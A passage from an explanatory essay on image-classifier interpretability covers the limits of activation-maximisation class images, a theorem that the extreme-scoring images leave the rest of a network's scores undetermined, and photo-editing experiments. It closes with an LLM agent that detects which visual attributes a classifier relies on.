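They also tested whether any unfamiliar image would do as badly, using photographs from two other datasets, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these datasets still resembled each other much more than class images resembled photographs, so this kind of unfamiliarity is not enough to explain the result. Drawings that the network classifies correctly would be a better comparison, because these test images were still photographs.

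The test may also exaggerate the mismatch because it compares activations position by position, and the largest layer has 802,816 activations. If a class image repeats a cat's ear in six places, the network may detect the same ear as in a photograph but in a different position, which would add little to the correlation. Photographs have an advantage because their main object is often near the centre. Averaging each filter's activations over all positions before comparing the images would show how much position affects the result.

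A class image could pass the test and still mislead viewers. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a dataset where every cow stands on grass, and a unit that responds only to the grass. A synthetic image of a cow on grass could activate the same units as the photographs, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

### Two classifiers with the same class image

A more basic problem is that even a perfect optimiser would find only the highest-scoring image, and we can infer little from that image about the scores of others. Suppose two classifiers each give a zebra score between 0 and 1 that depends only on how much of the animal is striped.

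| Share of the animal with stripes | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Half | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Three quarters | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

Both classifiers have the same class image, a fully striped animal, and the same lowest-scoring image, a plain one. But A scores a half-striped animal almost as low as the plain one, while B scores it almost as high as the fully striped one. The two extreme images and their scores are therefore not enough to tell the classifiers apart.

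Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any neural network, there is another with the same highest- and lowest-scoring images and the same scores for them, but different scores for other images. Any method that predicts scores from only those images and their scores will, for at least one of the two networks, be wrong about some image by at least half the range between the lowest and highest scores. Always guessing the middle of the range is never wrong by more than that. Even predicting whether a new image's score is closer to the maximum or the minimum can't be guaranteed to work from the extreme images alone.

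Knowing more about the function can restore predictability, but the assumptions have to be strong.

| What is known about the function | Do the extremes predict the rest? |
|---|---|
| It is constant | Yes |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes |
| It changes no faster than a known, low rate | Partly |
| It is linear, with several inputs between fixed limits | Not always |
| It only rises or only falls | No |
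| It is a neural network trained to minimise its errors | No |

Classifiers A and B illustrate the third row. If we knew that the score could rise by at most 0.12 for each additional tenth of the animal that is striped, a half-striped animal would have to score between 0.4 and 0.6, which would rule out both A and B. Adversarial training pushes a classifier towards this kind of limit, but only near its training images.

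The fourth row is more surprising. For example, two scores for an image with pixels x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, could be 0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂) and 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂). Both scores are lowest when only the second pixel is bright and highest when only the first is. But when both pixels are bright, the first score is 0.9 and the second is 0.1. The optimal images are the same because, with fixed limits, optimising a score moves each pixel to an extreme whatever the size of its weight. With a squared penalty in place of the limits, as in the four-pixel classifier, the optimal image has the same pattern as the weights, so the two scores have different optimal images.

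### Does the theorem make class images useless?

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that class images usually mislead. Borowski and colleagues' participants predicted responses well above chance, which Geirhos and colleagues agree is compatible with their proof. Training might tend to produce functions that people guess correctly, but nobody knows how often it does. The counterexamples cannot be dismissed as exotic, because functions as simple as A and B can serve as counterexamples.

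Geirhos and colleagues looked for evidence that the theory matters in practice. If simpler functions are easier to predict, people should make more accurate predictions for units whose gradient keeps nearly the same direction during optimisation. As expected, across 84 units in GoogLeNet, people tended to be less accurate when the direction changed more over the first steps (a correlation of −0.36). But how far the whole path departed from a straight line had almost no correlation with accuracy, so they treat the finding as preliminary.

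The theorem gives no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images, because knowing the five highest-scoring photographs in a dataset also leaves the rest of the function undetermined. More measurements help in either case. Recording the score at every step of a morph from a plain horse to a zebra would distinguish A from B, but it would cover only the images along that path.

Geirhos and colleagues also show that a model's owner can change the images that activation maximisation produces without noticeably changing how the model behaves on photographs. An outside auditor should therefore not rely on the synthesised images.

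They recommend using synthetic images for exploration and not for confirmation, which seems right. For example, the arms in Mordvintsev and colleagues' dumbbell images suggest that the classifier may use arms as a cue, but finding out whether it does so in photographs requires a separate test, which is fairly easy to run.

### Testing a hypothesis by editing photographs

To test the dumbbell hypothesis, a researcher could take a hundred photographs of dumbbells in someone's hand, replace the arm with background and measure the change in the dumbbell score. Comparing each photograph with its own edited version controls for differences in lighting and viewpoint between photographs. Any edit can change the score, so the researcher should also measure the effect of replacing an equally large area that contains no arm. If the first edit lowers the score by 3 on average and the second by 0.5, about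 2.5 of the drop is due to losing the arm.

Adding an arm to photographs of dumbbells on a rack would test whether the arm raises the dumbbell score when a dumbbell is already visible. Adding an arm to photographs of empty gyms would test whether the arm alone is enough for the classifier to label the image a dumbbell. A generative model can make these edits look realistic, but the researcher has to check that the model has not changed anything else.

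*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that automates this kind of investigation. The agent uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write and run small experiments. It can look up the photographs with the highest scores, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure how the scores change. It proposes an attribute that the classifier may depend on, such as flowers in pictures of vases, and revises the proposal in light of the results.

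To check the agent's conclusion, an image generator makes ten pictures of the object with the attribute and ten without it. If the two groups' scores do not differ enough, the agent looks at the exceptions and starts again. In one case, it first concluded that a classifier scored teddy bears higher in educational settings, then noticed that pictures of children playing with the bears scored highest. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

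Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models with known dependencies of 18 types, including colour, material and background. Each model combined an object detector with a second network that lowered the score when the chosen attribute was missing. A language model then judged which was closer to the truth, the agent's description or one from a simpler method. For strong dependencies it chose the agent's description 59 to 62 per cent of the time, a modest advantage over the 50 per cent that would mean no difference.

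Ten more models depended on two attributes each. Five gave a high score only if both were present, as in a wooden bench on a beach, and the other five did so if either one was present. The agent found both attributes in 80 per cent of the first group but 20 per cent of the second. A version of the agent without the checking step never found both.

The second group is harder because removing one attribute at a time may change nothing:

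| The photograph shows | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| A wooden bench on a beach | High | High |
| A wooden bench elsewhere | Low | High |
| A metal bench on a beach | Low | High |
| A metal bench elsewhere | Low | Low |

Suppose a classifier needs only one of two attributes, a wooden bench or a beach background, to assign a label. A researcher who started with a wooden bench on a beach and changed the material and background one at a time would see the same label each time and wrongly conclude that the classifier uses neither. Testing all four combinations avoids this mistake, but each further attribute doubles the number of combinations.

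The agent also concluded, plausibly, that two widely used models rely on background cues. It found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that YOLOv8, a model for detecting objects in traffic, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The final checks compared groups of generated pictures, which can differ in more than the intended attribute. Removing the crosswalk from real street photographs, with a control edit of the same size, would be a stronger test of the YOLOv8 claim.

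The agent did less well with unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons on men. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's priors limit which hypotheses it proposes. Class images might help, since the classifier's gradient can bring out a cue that neither a person nor a language model would propose. Running the agent on the same classifiers with and without class images would show whether the images help it find cues it otherwise misses.
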